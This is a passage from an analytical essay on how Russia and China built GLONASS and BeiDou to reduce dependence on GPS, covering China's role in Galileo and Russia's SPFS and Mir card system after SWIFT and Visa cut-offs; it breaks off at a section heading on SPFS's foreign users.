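Later official statements put more weight on security. *The Federal Russian Mission Oriented Program "GLONASS"* (Krasilshchikov, Klimov and colleagues, 2006) described the system as a "strategic element" of national security. It called for a national positioning service that Russia could control and guarantee, much as the European Commission wanted for Europe. But it also listed GPS among the systems that this service would use, which suggests that the government did not expect to lose GPS soon, though it may have wanted insurance against losing it. *GLONASS is the Strategic Resource of Russia* (2013), by Danilyuk, Revnivykh and colleagues, who worked for the organisations that ran the programme,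 gave users' growing demands and the need to keep Russia's leading position as the main reasons for developing GLONASS.

Outside observers were more willing to mention GPS. The Moscow Times' *The Great Glonass Game* (2010) attributes the revival partly to concern about dependence on the American system. DW's *Better Missiles* (2007) describes GLONASS as a counterweight to both GPS and Galileo, and quotes the arms control researcher Götz Neuneck, who thought the system would make Russian weapons more precise. The military argument is convincing even without an official document to support it, because Russian forces that relied on GPS would have had only the civilian signal, which American forces were preparing to jam in wartime.

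The timing, however, suggests that money mattered more than any change in the threat. GLONASS decayed in the late 1990s, while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. Russia paid for the revival after the degradation had ended and Russian public finances had recovered. If spending had depended on the quality of access to GPS, Russia would have spent more in the late 1990s and less afterwards. Russian officers may have worried about GPS throughout, but the government did not act on that worry until it could afford satellites, and better access to GPS did not dissuade it from buying them.

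A much more direct official warning of a cut-off came only in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Is There Life Without GPS* (Ageev, 2022) reports that Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, said the United States was considering disconnecting Russia from GPS as a sanction. GLONASS had been complete for more than ten years by then, so his statement is weak evidence of why Russia rebuilt it.

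### Late and over budget

President Vladimir Putin took a personal interest in the programme. In January 2006 he ordered a constellation of 18 satellites by the end of 2007 and 24 by the end of 2009, with performance comparable to GPS by 2010. The federal budget for GLONASS more than doubled, from 4.7 billion roubles in 2006 to 9.88 billion in 2007, according to GPS Daily's *First Deputy PM Ivanov Slams Agency Over Glonass Failings*.

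Russia missed these deadlines, largely because old satellites kept failing. It launched six in 2007 as planned but soon had to retire five old ones, as Inside GNSS's *Ivanov GLONASS Flap Obscures Program Reality* reports. Sergei Ivanov, the first deputy prime minister, publicly demanded that the heads of the space agency take personal responsibility. In December 2010 a rocket stage carrying too much fuel crashed into the Pacific with three new satellites on board. Russia finally restored the full constellation in October 2011. It had spent about 140 billion roubles, almost six times the planned amount, not adjusted for inflation.

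| Date | GLONASS satellites in service |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 12 |
| December 1995 | 24 |
| 2001 | 6 |
| June 2002 | 7 |
| September 2006 | 15 |
| August 2010 | 21 |
| October 2011 | 24 |
| March 2025 | 24 |

### How Russia created users

While Russia was rebuilding the constellation, its citizens were buying GPS receivers. In March 2007 Putin told ministers that people would choose GLONASS only if it worked better and cost less than GPS, according to Itar-Tass's *Putin hopes GLONASS satellite system will outperform GPS* (2007). He added that he was also counting on users' "healthy economic patriotism".

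A 2005 government ruling made GLONASS equipment compulsory on ships, some passenger vehicles and vehicles carrying hazardous freight, according to *Russia's defense minister sees GLONASS launched in Russia in 2007* (2006). In May 2007 Putin decreed that the civilian signals would be free for Russians and foreigners, and that navigation equipment bought for federal bodies should work with GLONASS, as GPS Daily's *Putin Makes Glonass Navigation System Free For Customers* reports.

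Early Russian receivers were hard to sell to buyers who could choose GPS models instead. The first one for cars, released in 2007, used both GPS and GLONASS signals but was much larger and more expensive than comparable GPS models. Officials had also promised that GLONASS would track Putin's dog. Oberg's *Russian Global Navigation System GLONASS Falling Short* (2008) quotes a Russian critic who objected that the tracking device needed "nothing smaller than a car battery" to run.

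In August 2010 Ivanov proposed a 25% import duty, starting in January 2011, on devices that could receive GPS but not GLONASS. A Russian businessman had asked for an import ban. By then Qualcomm, Broadcom and other large chip makers were adding GLONASS to their designs, and most new devices worldwide would soon support it, so the duty would have affected few devices. The threat of losing Russian customers may have influenced the chip makers, but they also had a technical reason to add GLONASS.

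GLONASS's extra satellites helped receivers in cities, as Galileo's later did. Krasilshchikov and colleagues calculated that adding nine GLONASS satellites to GPS would raise the average number in view in the Moscow region from five to eight. Even a half-finished GLONASS was therefore useful to GPS users, although it could not yet replace GPS.

Building receivers that used both GPS and GLONASS took some engineering because the two systems' signals differed. GPS satellites all send their civilian signal on the same frequency, and a receiver tells them apart by their codes. GLONASS satellites originally all used the same code on different frequencies, spaced 0.5625 megahertz apart around 1,602 megahertz. Fifteen channels were enough for 24 satellites because two on opposite sides of the Earth could share one. A combined receiver had to cover this wider band as well as the GPS frequency. The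 second generation of satellites, GLONASS-M, made combining the systems easier by broadcasting the difference between GPS time and GLONASS time. Russian and American officials also discussed a common signal design. The GPS/GLONASS Interoperability and Compatibility Working Group's *Joint Statement* (2006) reported progress, and newer GLONASS satellites transmit additional signals that receivers separate by code, as they do with GPS.

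Russia later extended its mandates to cars. Under a scheme called ERA-GLONASS, new vehicles had to carry a unit that calls the emergency services after a crash and reports the car's position. Danilyuk and colleagues defended the scheme on safety grounds, noting that between 26,000 and 35,000 people died on Russian roads each year and that 56% of victims died before reaching hospital. They also expected it to help the market for GLONASS services, since the units were to use receivers made in Russia.

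None of these measures required Russians to give up GPS. With receivers that used both GPS and GLONASS, Russia could protect civilian users against a GPS cut-off without making their service worse in the meantime.

### Imported parts and ageing satellites

The United States can no longer leave Russia without satellite navigation by withdrawing GPS, but Russia still depended on foreign suppliers to build its own satellites. It imported electronics for GLONASS-K, the third generation, that could withstand the radiation in orbit, which damages ordinary chips. Western sanctions restricted the supply after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The same confrontation led Russia to build SPFS, its replacement for SWIFT.

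In December 2014, Nikolay Testoyedov, head of the company that makes the satellites, said it could not get enough radiation-resistant electronics and would therefore build nine more GLONASS-K satellites while it finished designing an improved model, GLONASS-K2. The company had originally planned to launch only two GLONASS-K satellites, as prototypes, before moving to the new model. In 2015 Testoyedov still expected the first GLONASS-K2 to fly by early 2018, but it did not fly until August 2023.

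Some of the delays came before the sanctions, which began in 2014. In 2002 the Russian Aviation and Space Agency expected GLONASS-K to fly in 2005, but the first one flew in 2011.

Withholding components does not disable satellites already in orbit, so the effects take years to appear. Testoyedov's company also had eight other GLONASS-M satellites in storage when it finished its last one in July 2015, and Russia kept launching this older model until 2022. By March 2025 Russia had launched only seven satellites of the two newer types. At least 17 of the 24 satellites then in service must therefore have been GLONASS-Ms, which are designed to last seven years. The youngest will reach that age in 2029.

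To maintain a constellation of 24 satellites that each last ten years, Russia has to launch an average of 2.4 a year. It launched two between the start of 2023 and March 2025. Launches have continued since, including one by the Russian military on 7 November 2026 (Podvig 2026, *Glonass satellite in orbit*).

Accuracy has also fallen short of official claims. Danilyuk and colleagues report that in February 2012 Putin said the error had shrunk from 35 metres to 2.8 in five years and was almost as small as that of GPS. In September 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, promised to reduce it from 8 metres to the same 2.8 metres in 2027, according to Interfax's *Roscosmos Announces Improvement in GLONASS Accuracy to 2.8 m in 2027* (2026). Neither man explained how he measured the error, so the figures don't prove that GLONASS has become less accurate.

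## BeiDou: China's system and the story of the 1996 missiles

China formally started BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, in 1994. Many accounts trace it instead to March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States supposedly cut off the GPS signals that the missiles needed. The evidence for a cut-off is weak. In 2003 Europe let China take part in Galileo but refused it the system's restricted signal. This episode is less famous than the missile story, but it is better documented and more relevant to the question of offering a rival access.

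### From a proposal to a global service

In the 1980s, Chen Fangyun, a scientist who helped found a state programme for advanced technology, and his colleagues proposed a simple regional navigation system for China's national defence. Qian Xuesen, one of China's most influential scientists, and Bu Qingjun, a military officer, also pressed the leadership to approve it. Some leaders saw no reason to replace GPS, which China could already use for free, according to *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014). Money was also short, and human spaceflight had priority. The engineers could build prototypes only after the government moved resources from other programmes.

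Free access to GPS therefore helped delay a Chinese system. It is hard to say by how much, because China was poor and had other priorities in space, so it might have waited anyway.

Pictures of American precision weapons at work in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened Chinese strategists' belief that navigation satellites mattered in war, according to *China's BeiDou* (Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden, 2023). China formally began the BeiDou project in 1994, according to *Better rubidium clocks increase BeiDou satnav accuracy* (Space War, 2017), a reprint of a Chinese state news report. China launched the first satellites in 2000. BeiDou served only China at first, then the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2020.

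In 1993, between the Gulf War and the approval, the United States suspected the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo vessel, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. The EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment, China's Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS* says that the ship's GPS was blocked and that this sped up China's plans for its own system.

The timing fits, since China approved BeiDou a year later, but the claim about GPS is poorly documented. The United States could not have withheld the GPS broadcast from a single ship, so it would have had to jam the ship's receiver from nearby. A naval vessel shadowing the *Yinhe* could have done that, but there is no firm evidence that one did.

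### The lost missiles

The story about the missiles became public 13 years after the event. In November 2009, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan's report for a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted an unnamed retired senior Chinese military official. He said that the army had fired three missiles into the East China Sea, 18.5 kilometres from the Taiwanese military base at Keelung. The first hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third". According to Chan, no senior officer had publicly given this account before.

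Later writers disagree about this witness's rank. Sewall and colleagues call him a retired general, while Swarajya's *GPS gave America an edge until China's navigation network surpassed it* calls him a retired senior colonel. Chan's report also wrongly links the crisis to Taiwanese president Lee Teng-hui's description of relations with China as "state-to-state", a phrase he did not introduce until 1999.

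People became more certain of the story as they retold it. Goward (2023), in *PNT, Sovereignty, & BeiDou Genesis*, writes that China blamed the United States for altering or denying the GPS signals that guided the missiles. Goward heads a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation. Sewall and colleagues are more careful, referring to an "alleged disruption", and the South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* mentions only "suggestions" that American interference caused the loss.

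There is no firm public evidence that the missiles used GPS. A ballistic missile can steer with gyroscopes and accelerometers, which need no outside signal. The officer's words are also ambiguous, since losing track of a missile could mean a problem with the tracking equipment rather than with the missile's guidance.

If the missiles did use GPS, the United States could have interfered by increasing the deliberate error in the civilian signal or by switching satellites off. Its operators could not confine the error to one region, so users across the world would have noticed. The American government's *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* states that it has never deactivated GPS since declaring it operational in 1995, and argues that the evidence of any interruption to the civilian service would be "obvious and widespread". It does not mention 1996 specifically.

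The United States could also have jammed the signal near Taiwan, where it had sent two aircraft carrier groups. Local jamming would have left no trace in receivers elsewhere, so the government's general denial doesn't rule it out. But jamming would probably also have disrupted ships and aircraft around Keelung. An ordinary fault in the missiles or the tracking system would explain the loss just as well, without any American action.

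Even if Washington never cut off GPS, Chinese commanders may have believed that it had and acted on that belief, which would have given them the same reason to want their own system. But the crisis can't explain why China started BeiDou, because China approved the programme in 1994, after proposals in the 1980s. Goward describes the humiliation as having "birthed a 24-year effort", which dates the programme from 1996 and leaves out this earlier history.

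The officer made a narrower claim. In the version Sewall and colleagues quote, he said the incident persuaded the army to develop a global system, "no matter how huge the cost". This is possible, because the system China had approved in 1994 was regional. But China did not tell European officials about plans for a global one until 2006. Pollpeter and colleagues attribute the expansion to a richer government, leaders' growing wish to end reliance on GPS, and the prospect of a commercial industry. The missile crisis may have contributed to that wish, but China, like Russia, spent the money when it could afford to.

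### Finding a position with two satellites

The first system, BeiDou-1, needed far fewer satellites than GPS because the user's equipment transmitted as well as received. It had two satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays over the same place. A fix worked roughly as follows:

1. A ground station sent a signal through one of the satellites to the user's terminal.
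2. The terminal replied through both satellites.
3. The station timed the replies and worked out the terminal's distance from each satellite.
4. The station combined the two distances with the terminal's height, usually from a terrain map, and calculated the position.
5. It sent the answer back to the terminal by satellite.

For a signal that goes out and returns through the same satellite, the distance is:

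r = c·t/2 − d

Here r is the distance from the satellite to the terminal, c is the speed of light, t is the time for the whole round trip, and d is the known distance from the station to the satellite. The formula leaves out delays inside the equipment. If the round trip takes 0.5 seconds and the station is 37,500 kilometres from the satellite, the terminal is about 37,450 kilometres from it.

Each distance places the terminal on a sphere around a satellite, and the two spheres meet in a circle. If the terminal's height is known, only two points on the circle are possible, one north of the equator and the other at the same latitude south of it. The station could discard the southern one because the users were in China. The terminal didn't need an accurate clock because the station's clock timed both the signal's departure and its return.

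BeiDou-1 went into operation in 2003 with an accuracy of 20 metres, according to Pollpeter and colleagues. Users could also send text messages of up to 120 characters. During the rescue work after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, the Chinese press praised the messaging rather than the positioning.

The design was cheap but poorly suited to a modern military. A soldier or ship had to transmit to get a position, and an enemy could detect the transmission. The ground station had to calculate every fix, so its capacity limited the number of users, and an attack on it could disable the service. The signals also took about three quarters of a second to travel the full route, and a missile flying at 2 kilometres a second would move 1.5 kilometres in that time. The two satellites were over the equator near China's longitude, so they could not cover the world, and they gave poor north–south positions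 to users near the equator.

China therefore changed to the method GPS uses, in which satellites broadcast and receivers calculate their own positions. BeiDou-2 kept some satellites in geostationary orbit, which still carried text messages. Others went into inclined orbits that take a day to complete, so they swing north and south over the same range of longitudes. They spend much of their time high in the Asian sky, where tall buildings are less likely to block their signals. These orbits let China serve its own region long before it had enough satellites to cover the world. A constellation of only lower satellites that circle the whole Earth, like those of GPS, gives little continuous service anywhere until it is nearly complete.

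| | BeiDou-1 | BeiDou-2 | BeiDou-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of service | 2003 | 2012 | 2020 |
| Satellites | 2, and a third by 2006 | 15 | 30 |
| Coverage | China | Asia-Pacific | World |
| What calculates the position | Ground station | Receiver | Receiver |

### A partner in Galileo

While BeiDou-1 was entering service, China also joined the European project, Galileo, signing an agreement with the European Union in Beijing on 30 October 2003. China pledged €200 million (about $230 million at the time), according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher*. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* puts the contribution at at least €230 million, possibly through confusion with the dollar figure.

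The agreement covered research, manufacturing, market development, technical standards, radio frequencies and certification, according to Times Higher Education's *EU and China are set to collaborate on GALILEO*. It also opened the way for China to take a stake in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body managing the system's development. But the agreement was on civil navigation, as stated in the title of the European Commission's draft, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Proposed Council Decision on the Cooperation Agreement* (2003).

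Both sides had commercial reasons to work together on Galileo. According to Astrospace's *Il sistema di navigazione BeiDou e le sue radici europee* (2020), the project was already delayed and needed money, and Europeans hoped to sell its services in China. China set up China Galileo Industries, a company made up of state bodies, to take part. In March 2005 the Chinese government chose four state-owned space companies to oversee its share of the research. Lague reported in *GPS substitute for China?* (2005) that Western defence experts warned Beijing would gain militarily from the work.

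Chinese firms signed their first three contracts in July 2005, including one for a land transport system and another for better navigation and communication on fishing boats, according to Taipei Times (2005). China had set aside €70 million of its €200 million for applications designed for particular users. The contracts looked harmless because such applications would help Galileo find customers but teach a company little about building navigation satellites.

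China had bought a role in Galileo's development phase, and it also wanted the Public Regulated Service, Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. In 2006 SpaceNews reported that Europe would not open this signal to outside governments, although China and India had asked for access. A new Supervisory Authority was due to take control of Galileo in 2007 and would have at least some oversight of the encrypted signal. One European official told SpaceNews that this change of ownership might end the partnership with China within the year.

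In the same months, Chinese officials told their European counterparts that they would expand BeiDou into a global constellation called Compass, later renamed BeiDou-2. They said that Galileo was a commercial venture for them, while Compass was a strategic interest.

The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) quotes Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying, "We felt that we were not treated equally." He added that Europe had made China understand that it had no great need to join Galileo. Europe had turned down America's 1998 offer for much the same reason, since Washington would not share control of GPS.

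At the time it was unclear whether China intended to build a global system. *Compass Chinese satnav or Galileo bluff* (2006) considered whether China wanted to act alone after feeling betrayed or was threatening to compete to win a larger role in Galileo. China had ordered only 18 to 20 rubidium clocks, too few for a global constellation of at least 21 satellites. With hindsight, the order fits a plan to build a regional system first. A pure bluff is unlikely because China went on to build Compass, but if it was a bluff, a better offer might have stopped the project.

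Astrospace, drawing on an investigation by David Lague for Reuters, concludes that China planned from the beginning to use Galileo to acquire knowledge for its own constellation. That is hard to prove, because a government can join a foreign project both to use it and to learn from it. But China had its own satellites in orbit before it signed on to Galileo, and it announced a global system while it was still a partner. It never relied on Galileo alone, so Europe's refusal removed at most one reason to hold back.

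### The overlapping frequency

China planned to broadcast its own encrypted signal on the frequencies that Galileo's Public Regulated Service was going to use. European forces would then be unable to jam the Chinese signal in a war without jamming their own, the same problem the United States had faced before the 2004 agreement. According to The Christian Science Monitor, no law prevented the overlap as long as the signals did not interfere with each other.

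The overlap also threatened Galileo's finances. SpaceNews reported in June 2006 that the companies negotiating to run the system expected around 20% of future revenue to come from European governments using the encrypted service. Military and security agencies would be less willing to pay for a signal they could not protect.

Europe could not persuade China to move its signal, though it had moved its own at Washington's urging. The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese* reports that at talks in Pasadena in December 2008, China agreed with the United States on a few minor issues but still refused to change its frequencies. Years later, European officials still called the signal overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU", according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*.

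At an event covered by Inside GNSS, former US Air Force officer Brian Weeden suggested that the dispute was an example of China responding to a slight in a calculated way. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, wrote that Beijing might use the issue to gain leverage over European policy. China may also have had a simpler motive, because an overlap protects its signal from European jamming.

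### What China learned, and the clocks

Lague's *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* (2013), published eight years after his first article, drew on diplomatic cables, technical journals and interviews with European researchers. He concluded that know-how for BeiDou had come from the Galileo partnership. A year earlier, technicians at Septentrio, a Belgian receiver maker, had tested the new Chinese signal. The company's sales manager said the signal was better than one would expect from a first attempt.

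Pollpeter and colleagues, writing at about the same time, found less evidence of a short cut. They calculated that China would have taken 34 years to complete a global system if it finished in 2020, whereas the United States took 22 years from the start of GPS in 1973. They also judged BeiDou's accuracy of 10 metres to be worse than that of GPS. European expertise may still have improved the second generation without making the whole programme quick, since a lack of money had caused much of the early delay.

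BeiDou's clearest use of foreign technology is in the atomic clocks that time its signals. The first second-generation satellite reportedly carried only Chinese clocks, and it had trouble keeping time. Later satellites used Chinese rubidium clocks, with Swiss ones made by SpectraTime as backups.

The Chinese clocks came from an institute of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. By 2014 they matched the clocks on older GPS satellites but not those on the newest. Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that Chinese manufacturers had copied the Swiss design, but could not rule it out. China kept Swiss clocks as backups, so it could put its own into service before it fully trusted them.

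In November 2017, China launched two third-generation satellites with better rubidium clocks. Space War reports that Yang Changfeng, BeiDou's chief designer, put their stability at about one part in 100 trillion, or one second in three million years. A clock drifting at that rate would be off by just under a billionth of a second after a day, which adds about 26 centimetres to the error in distance. Ground stations correct the clocks regularly, but steadier clocks keep positions accurate for longer between corrections.

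Chinese engineers solved other problems at home. In 2007 electromagnetic interference degraded the signals so badly that it threatened the whole programme. Officials say a team of student engineers at a defence university found a solution.

### Who uses BeiDou

Pollpeter and colleagues report that China was spending about $8 billion to turn BeiDou into a global system, roughly what other governments spent on theirs. They also cite a plan to spend a total of 60 billion yuan by 2020, and a calculation that BeiDou receivers would need 70% of the Chinese market to offset that sum. In 2010 GPS still had 95% of that market. A basic BeiDou receiver cost several times as much as a comparable GPS one, and Chinese banks, power stations, transport and internet systems also used GPS.

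Even the armed forces used both BeiDou and GPS. On border patrols, troops relied on BeiDou for messages and approximate positions, but they still seemed to use GPS when they needed precision. In 2012 BeiDou had 120,000 users, although its designers had planned for 800,000.

China promoted BeiDou with subsidies, cheap loans and procurement rules. Foreign manufacturers also helped. Samsung and Qualcomm began to support BeiDou in smartphones in 2013, and most of the industry moved to chips that combine several navigation systems. In 2020 the Chinese government reportedly urged carmakers to include BeiDou in their navigation units within two years. Like Russia, China ended its dependence by adding a second system to people's receivers while they continued to use GPS.

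Sewall and colleagues, citing Chinese state media, report that more than a billion people in over 200 countries used BeiDou by 2022. *China's Navigation System Was Born From Rage. Now It's Winning*, a Sharp by Swarajya newsletter that also repeats the missile story, reports 56 Chinese navigation satellites in 2025, compared with 31 American ones, and 288 million smartphones that use BeiDou. It also says BeiDou generates $79.9 billion a year. Sewall and colleagues give a similar figure, $68.3 billion in 2021, for the output of China's whole satellite navigation industry, so the newsletter's figure probably also includes receivers and services that use GPS.

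Having more satellites gives users a better choice of signals, though the number alone does not determine accuracy. Sewall and colleagues report that in 130 of 195 countries, users see BeiDou satellites more often than GPS ones. China also has 120 monitoring stations abroad, while the United States has 11. In some areas China has built additional reference stations that broadcast corrections, which can reduce the error to a few centimetres. It sells this equipment together with railways and other infrastructure, so some countries may come to depend on China for navigation as China once depended on the United States. Sewall and colleagues warn that Beijing could disrupt or exploit the service, but they call their analysis of such threats speculative.

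Because China has BeiDou, Washington can no longer leave it without satellite navigation by changing or withdrawing GPS, but BeiDou's signals can still be jammed. In March 2026, amid rumours that Iran was using BeiDou to aim weapons at American and Israeli targets, the military analyst Patricia Marins called BeiDou's military signal "essentially unjammable". Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, rejected this in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026), saying that BeiDou's engineers face the same physics as everyone else.

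China's plans for the next generation reflect this weakness. A government paper of January 2022 set 2027 as the target for a national positioning and timing system centred on BeiDou. A later Chinese paper, which RNT Foundation's *Patton* (2024) summarises, discusses low-orbit navigation satellites, equipment for deep space and the deep sea, and low-frequency ground transmitters. Low satellites are closer to users, so their signals can arrive stronger and are harder to drown out. The ground transmitters include Loran, an older radio navigation system that works without satellites. China has upgraded its Loran network, which reaches about 1,600 kilometres out to sea. Goward quotes a research paper that justifies keeping the network in case signals from space "are no longer available".

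## SPFS: Russia's replacement for SWIFT

There is no firm evidence that the United States has ever cut a country off from GPS, but SWIFT has disconnected banks in Iran and Russia. Russia created its own messaging network, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS), in 2014, and its largest banks lost access to SWIFT in 2022. The Russian case therefore shows how a sovereign alternative performs after a cut-off, which the navigation cases cannot. SPFS took over almost all messaging between banks inside Russia, but it has few users abroad, and Russian companies have had to find other ways to pay for foreign trade.

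### The Iranian precedent

On 15 March 2012, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) extended EU sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. It prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian organisations already under EU financial sanctions. Two days later SWIFT cut off some 30 Iranian banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). In its announcement, SWIFT (2012) called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

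In January 2016, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme, the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, without an EU order. American pressure explains this more convincingly than SWIFT's stated reason, which was to protect the stability and integrity of the global financial system. The United States had just restored its own sanctions on Iran and had warned SWIFT that it could face penalties. European governments opposed the American policy and later set up INSTEX, a small channel for trade with Iran.

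SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018, too late to influence Russia's decision to build SPFS. But the suspension confirmed that Russia could not rely on European goodwill alone, because the banks lost access while the EU was trying to keep trade with Iran going.

### The threats of 2014

In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and the United States imposed sanctions on Bank Rossiya and on the main owners of another Russian bank, SMP Bank. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving both banks' cards. A card payment in a Moscow shop generally passed through the American companies' networks, even if the customer and the shop both used Russian banks. Sanctions could therefore interrupt purchases within Russia.

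Russia's next worry was losing access to SWIFT. Britain suggested blocking that access before an EU summit in August, according to Treasury & Risk (2014), an American trade magazine. Global Trade Review's *Swift "singled out" in expulsion call* reports that in September the European Parliament called on the EU to "consider excluding Russia" from SWIFT, and that SWIFT complained of "discriminatory and unequal treatment".

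On 6 October, SWIFT (2014) said that it would not disconnect anyone in response to political pressure and had no authority to decide on sanctions. This can't have reassured Moscow much, because SWIFT also said it complied fully with European law, and EU governments could order a disconnection whenever they agreed on one. In the Iranian case, SWIFT had carried out the order within two days. The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, belonged to a forum set up in 2012 to share information about the oversight of SWIFT, but membership gave it no means of stopping an EU order.

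Russia built SPFS in response to a 2014 threat to cut its banks off from SWIFT, even though the EU did not cut off any that year. This took much less time than the ten-year restoration of GLONASS because a messaging network needs no satellites, and the central bank already regulated all the domestic banks that would have to join.

### A national card system

In 2014 the Bank of Russia set up the National Payment Card System, a company known by its Russian initials, NSPK. According to the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System*, NSPK's two main tasks are running Mir, a Russian card brand, and processing payments made inside Russia with foreign-brand cards.

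Once NSPK's computers processed payments on foreign-brand cards, a Visa card from a Russian bank could work in a Russian shop without Visa's help. This protected Russians before many of them had a Mir card. Customers didn't have to change their cards or habits, just as phone users didn't have to give up GPS when manufacturers added GLONASS.

The state also created users for Mir. Pensioners, public employees and people on welfare all receive Mir cards. By April 2026 banks had issued 493.9 million of them, more than three for every resident.

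### How SPFS works

SPFS does the same job as SWIFT, and the Bank of Russia runs it around the clock. A bank can connect directly or through a service bureau, a company that provides the connection. To join, a foreign bank must send an application form with certified copies of its registration documents, translated into Russian.

The system accepts three kinds of message:

- messages in SWIFT's own formats
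- messages in ISO 20022, an international standard for financial data
- messages in formats that the users have designed themselves

SPFS accepted SWIFT's message formats, which made it easier for banks to switch. Their software already produced messages in those formats, so they could send much the same instructions through SPFS. Each user can also choose which other banks may send it messages and which types of message it will receive.

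Like SWIFT, SPFS carries payment instructions but does not move money. The Bank of Russia tells prospective users that the system is useful only if the institutions have correspondent relations. SPFS can deliver an instruction from a bank in Kazan to one in Yerevan, Armenia, but the payment requires an account at the Armenian bank or at a correspondent that both banks use.

Russian banks can easily meet this condition inside Russia because they have rouble accounts at the central bank. Abroad, each connection requires a foreign bank that is willing to hold an account for a Russian bank. Sanctions can make the foreign bank refuse, whichever network carries the message.

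### The disconnections since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within days EU governments agreed to cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, which they had declined to do in 2014. In March they named seven banks but left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European buyers paid for Russian oil and gas through them. They added Sberbank in June. SWIFT also disconnected the named banks' subsidiaries in Russia and some banks in Belarus.

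| Date | Russian banks |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2022 | Bank Otkritie, Bank Rossiya, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Sovcombank, VEB, VTB |
| 14 June 2022 | Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow, Rosselkhozbank |
| March and July 2025 | Two further groups |
| April 2026 | 20 more |
| July 2026 | 33 more |
| November 2026 (proposed) | About 60 more |

The 2022 dates are when the ban took effect, and the 2026 dates are when the EU adopted or proposed a measure. In July 2025 the EU replaced the messaging ban with a broader transaction ban, which forbids European companies from doing any business with a listed bank. A listed bank still loses access to SWIFT, and it also can't deal with European banks by any other route.

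The April 2026 figure comes from The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet,' energy trade loopholes*, and the July one from its *EU ramps up Russian sanctions*. The July measures mostly hit small and regional banks, according to *EU-Sanktionspaket gegen Russland trifft Krypto-Dienste ganzer Drittstaaten*, a report by the Swiss cryptocurrency news site CVJ.CH. These smaller banks had been handling some of the payments that the big banks could no longer make. The site counts more than 100 Russian banks under some form of EU sanctions after July, over half of the 213 with international connections.

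The EU went further on 16 November 2026, when it imposed sanctions on 101 organisations in banking, finance and energy, according to the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, titled an article *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*. A week after the November sanctions, the European Commission proposed removing about 60 more banks from SWIFT, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*. EU governments still had to approve the proposal.

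### What kept working inside Russia

Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. Their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but continued to work in Russia, because NSPK was processing the domestic payments. The two companies could therefore no longer disable a bank's cards in Russian shops, as they could in 2014.

Banks that had lost SWIFT could send their domestic messages through SPFS. From October 2023 the central bank required all Russian banks to use SPFS or a similar Russian system for messages about domestic transactions. In April 2024 its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament that more than 98% of domestic messages went through SPFS, according to TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*. The high share reflects this requirement as well as the system's merits.

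Total SPFS traffic fell by 11% in 2025. The central bank attributes this to several large banks temporarily moving their messages to its own payment system early in the year (Interfax, *Number of SPFS participants fell to 573 in the first half of the year*, 2026). Those messages still travelled through a Russian system, so the fall doesn't mean banks went back to SWIFT.

Russians can also send each other money instantly by mobile phone number through the Faster Payments System, which the central bank launched in 2019. By July 2026 it connected 224 banks and had handled 52.5 billion transactions worth 279.8 trillion roubles, an average of about 5,300 roubles each.

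Russian traffic on SWIFT has shrunk accordingly. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine gives the most detailed public figures in *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025).

| Period | SWIFT messages sent by Russian users | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 157 million | |
| 2022 | 70 million | −55.5% |
| 2023 | 24 million | −65.7% |
| 2024 | 18 million | −25.3% |
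| First half of 2025 | 8 million | −6.6% |

The 2021 figure is calculated from the next row, where a fall of 55.5% left 70 million messages, so there were about 157 million before the fall. The last change is presumably relative to the first half of 2024. The agency also reports that 93 Russian financial institutions had lost access to SWIFT by December 2025 and that none had regained it.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that sanctions work, and its intelligence service does not explain how it obtained the numbers. One would still expect a steep fall after the largest banks lost access. But the fall is a poor measure of damage to Russian trade, because part of the lost traffic was domestic. The agency reports that domestic messages on SWIFT almost disappeared, and SPFS was carrying nearly all domestic messages by 2024.

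Judging by these figures, many Russian banks did not move to SPFS until they had to. Russian users still sent some 157 million SWIFT messages in 2021, seven years after the central bank had created an alternative. Although banks had continued to prefer SWIFT, SPFS was useful in 2022 because it already existed. Russia still had some access to SWIFT in early 2025, when its users sent 8 million messages.

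### Why SPFS has few users abroad

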